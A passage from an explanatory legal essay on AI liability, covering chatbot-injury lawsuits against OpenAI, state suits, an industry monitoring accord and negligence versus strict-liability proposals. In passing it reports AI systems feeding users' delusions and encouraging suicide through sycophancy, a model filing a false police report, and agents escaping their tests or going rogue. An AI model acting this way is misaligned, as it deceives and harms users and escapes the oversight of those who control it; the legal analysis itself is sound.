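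The group and other lawyers filed more cases in October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists the legal theories as product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. The last resembles the California crime of deliberately encouraging a suicide, but it would require proving a state of mind that is difficult to attribute to a company through its chatbot.

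Other suits involve different injuries:

- Medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.
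- Mental illness. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, as Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported.
- Violence by users. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out the case. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

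No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is defective or whether it caused any of these injuries. In its February article, Arnold & Porter expected the cases to proceed in two stages. Defendants would first argue that they are immune under the First Amendment or Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In social media cases, judges have allowed some claims to go forward by distinguishing a platform's design from its users' posts. Section 230 may protect chatbot developers even less, because their models generate the text themselves.

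If the claims survive, the parties would argue over injury, causation and alternative designs. Arnold & Porter cites *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), in which a federal judge in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. That rule would not affect a claim over a suicide, but it could defeat one over delusions alone. In cases over suicide or psychosis, the defendant will probably blame earlier illness or pressures in the person's life, and each family will need its own expert evidence on causation.

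In *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, and in *Brooks v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to protect users by setting up safety teams and publicly emphasising users' well-being. Arnold & Porter observes that courts have not accepted a broad duty based on general safety commitments, and expects the claims to depend on how specific the promises were and whether anyone relied on them. A ruling on this theory would be the best available indication of how a court would treat a similar claim based on the accord.

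### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these eight complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages.

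The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, particularly parents, that its products were safe without a basis for saying so. They describe a chatbot that promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI has responded that its protections for young users lead the industry.

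These are mostly deception claims, so the states can succeed without proving that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT had a design defect. But the complaints show how government lawyers use voluntary promises. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge, also not required by law, to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of what they call a façade of safety.

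The accord could soon supply similar evidence. It contained no deadlines when the companies signed it, but they have since set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a date it announced will find it harder to say that it is still choosing an auditor, and an attorney general could cite the missed date in a complaint.

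Iowa's suit is closest to the accord's subject because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The other complaints also cite the Hugging Face breach, but as one example among many. Even in Iowa's suit, the accord would be weak evidence about tests OpenAI ran before September.

In California, four advocacy groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, have instead asked for an injunction under the state's unfair competition law. The examples in their complaint include a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The complaint alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. If so, the four layers would be inadequate however well the companies carried them out.

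### Chatbot injuries and the word "alignment"

None of the pending suits over suicide, delusion or medical advice involves the hacking, biological or chemical threats that the accord gives as examples. To rely on the accord, a plaintiff in one of these suits would have to argue that its call to monitor the "alignment" of models, including those in public use, also covers these injuries.

There is a fair argument for this reading. Researchers generally treat sycophancy as an alignment problem, because developers usually want a model to be truthful and helpful, but training can reward it for being agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering, and its published guidance says its models should not be sycophantic. If a model encourages a user's delusions against its developer's instructions, it is misaligned in the ordinary technical sense. The accord also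 begins by saying, as quoted in Free Press Journal, that companies should develop technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". That suggests concern for customers as well as national security.

The argument against it is stronger. When a general phrase comes with specific examples, lawyers usually read it as covering things of the same type, and the accord's examples are all large-scale security threats. The companies could easily have named suicide and the safety of children if they had meant to include them, since both had been in the news and the courts for more than a year.

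The term "alignment" also fits poorly with the plaintiffs' own case. Many allege that OpenAI chose a design that kept people talking and that the harm was a foreseeable result. On that account, the model was doing roughly what its developer wanted. The rules allow a plaintiff to plead misalignment as an alternative theory, but a jury may find it odd to hear that the company intended the behaviour and also failed to notice it.

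Timing also makes the accord less useful in most of the existing cases. Juries judge a design by what was feasible when the developer supplied the product, and the accord came more than two years after GPT-4o's release. It would be more useful in a case about a 2027 model, where the January standards could matter a good deal. If they require companies to watch for conversations with users in crisis, a plaintiff will no longer need to rely on a broad reading of "alignment". If they cover only hacking and weapons, a developer can cite them as evidence that the accord never concerned these injuries.

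The accord would somewhat help these plaintiffs even if read narrowly. A company that can monitor conversations for signs of a chemical attack would struggle to claim that it cannot monitor them for signs of suicide. A better defense might be that people discuss suicide far more often and for many innocent reasons, so false alarms would be more common and more harmful.

### The case for keeping negligence

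All these claims leave open whether reasonable care is the right test for frontier AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, offers a qualified defence of negligence in a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He observes that most scholars who write about AI liability have been hostile to negligence.

He thinks negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible enough to cover whatever they do as tools, speakers or agents. An article in Lawfare similarly points out that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. Negligence therefore covers internal tests and harm to strangers, which product liability may not.

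Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. For example, an open-weight model might bring the public $10 billion in benefits, earn its developer $1 billion, and cause $2 billion in harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The public would be better off by $8 billion if the developer released the model. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $2 billion and lose money, so it would not release it. Under negligence, it would owe nothing, but the victims would bear the $2 billion themselves, and they may have received few of the benefits.

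Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care in negligence law to some financial and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That could help companies in Hugging Face's position, for which the economic-loss rule is a serious obstacle.

Ramakrishnan's other change is a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a new car's steering locks on an empty road, a court may let the jury infer a defect even though the crash destroyed the evidence. Negligence law already has a limited version of this doctrine. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man, and the court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows if people take care. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model does something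 closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

At present, a patient injured when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network has to show which control failed and what a careful company would have done. The accord may help the patient do this. Under the malfunction doctrine, the break-in alone would get the case to a jury. The developer would then have more reason than the patient to bring up the four layers, because it would want to explain how careful it had been.

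Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough, under negligence or any other rule. He argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about them. Anthropic's account of its incidents, for example, would be very useful to a plaintiff. He therefore wants regulation in which a government body or credibly neutral experts check that developers investigate properly. The accord's external auditor resembles those experts, but the company chooses the auditor and can ignore its advice.

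Other scholars would adjust negligence differently. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but an autonomous agent may cause harm that nobody predicted. Abungu (2026) proposes that judges decide whether a duty exists using broad categories that favour plaintiffs, and consider the detailed facts when they assess breach and proximate cause. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes three cases: a person uses an agent purely as a tool, the two plan together, or the agent drifts from the user's instructions on its own. Yao argues that existing product liability rules work for tools. The accord is most relevant to drifting agents, because a user who gave a harmless instruction bears little blame and attention shifts to the developer's controls.

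### Harm that reasonable care does not prevent

Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, has raised the more basic concern that some agents may go rogue no matter how careful their developers are. People hurt by those agents would then recover nothing from the developer in negligence.

The 2026 incidents only partly support this. A careful check would have caught the open connections in Anthropic's tests. The unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents out in July is closer to the kind of accident Hawthorne has in mind, although OpenAI had received warnings beforehand.

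Juries may also find developers liable more often than negligence doctrine supports. If jurors treat a model's unexpected conduct as proof of inadequate safeguards, as Monroy warned, careful developers will sometimes lose negligence cases and the gap that worries Hawthorne will be smaller. Compensation would then be haphazard, because it would depend on jurors misapplying their instructions.

Courts already impose strict liability for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. After the Hugging Face breach, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that they should do the same for advanced AI, because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that developers cannot fully remove.

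Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity qualifies for strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Whether frontier AI meets the second condition depends on which activity the court considers, since more than a billion people use AI but only a few companies train frontier models. The first condition is harder to satisfy because the incidents disclosed so far damaged data and systems but injured nobody.

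Judges have also been reluctant to extend strict liability to accidents that care would have prevented. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical in a railway yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the shipper. He reasoned that someone's carelessness had probably caused the leak, and that negligence law could deal with carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the case with some force, though doing so would mean stressing that their own incidents were avoidable.

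An argument for strict liability can also rest on fairness. In *‘Strict liability’*, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology (not the Desai who runs the assessment firm Schellman) supports it for AI because it would move risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes. Porcaro's argument depends on how dangerous the technology is, but Desai's would apply even if the danger were modest, so long as the developer profits from the technology and the victim does not.

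### A strict-liability bill for catastrophes

Legislatures can impose strict liability by statute before courts do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a model bill that any state could adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity and makes the developer liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

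It applies to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a figure each state could change. A harm is catastrophic if it involves at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness for 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

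Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of one developer's models. This could matter for chatbots, because a single suicide is far below the threshold but a hundred deaths in a year that a court traced to ChatGPT would meet it. Each family would have to help prove the total, which would be very hard given how much the parties already dispute causation in individual cases. The Hugging Face breach would fall outside the bill unless a court considered the site critical infrastructure.

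The bill would also make every developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss, leaving them to divide it among themselves. The publisher of an open-weight model would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving models others built from it. Hospitals and other businesses that only deploy a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability on to them.

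The accord would have almost no role in deciding liability under such a law. One of the bill's findings is that a company carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable whether or not it complied with industry practice. A developer with excellent controls, a thorough auditor and an active board committee would owe the same compensation as one with none of them, and the plaintiff would not have to show that any of the four layers was missing. If several developers shared liability, each one's share would depend mainly on how much it had contributed to the harm, with no reduction for having followed the accord.

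It could still matter in limited circumstances. The bill preserves negligence claims, which people with smaller losses would continue to need. A jury deciding on punitive damages would also want to know how the developer had behaved.

Strict liability might lead companies to adopt the four layers anyway. A developer that must pay for every catastrophe saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It would pay for a worthwhile audit without a court having to decide whether careful companies use auditors. It might also find a cheaper precaution that the accord doesn't mention.

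Strict liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when the possible loss exceeds what the developer can pay. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $50 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance. The largest risks would probably require combining strict liability with rules that apply before an accident. Ramakrishnan considers such rules necessary in any case.

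### Federal liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced in September 2025, is much closer to existing product liability law. According to Arnold & Porter, it would classify certain AI systems as products and let people sue developers and deployers for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability. It would therefore answer the question that the *Garcia* settlement left to other courts.

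The accord could still matter under that bill, because a negligent design claim depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. A plaintiff might offer it to show that monitoring was feasible, much as under *Kim*. It would matter less to the strict-liability claim, and how much less would depend on whether federal courts followed Pennsylvania or California on evidence of industry practice.

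Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties went further in 2026, seeking to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. The senators argued that this would give companies a stronger incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would also make the accord relevant to a company's state of mind, which prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes. A company that had built real controls and acted on its auditor's warnings could use its records of doing so to deny that it had been reckless.

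Arnold & Porter warned that plaintiffs may cite the AI LEAD Act as evidence of foreseeable risks and evolving standards of care even if Congress never passes it. But a judge might well keep an unpassed bill from the jury, since legislators introduce thousands of bills that never become law.
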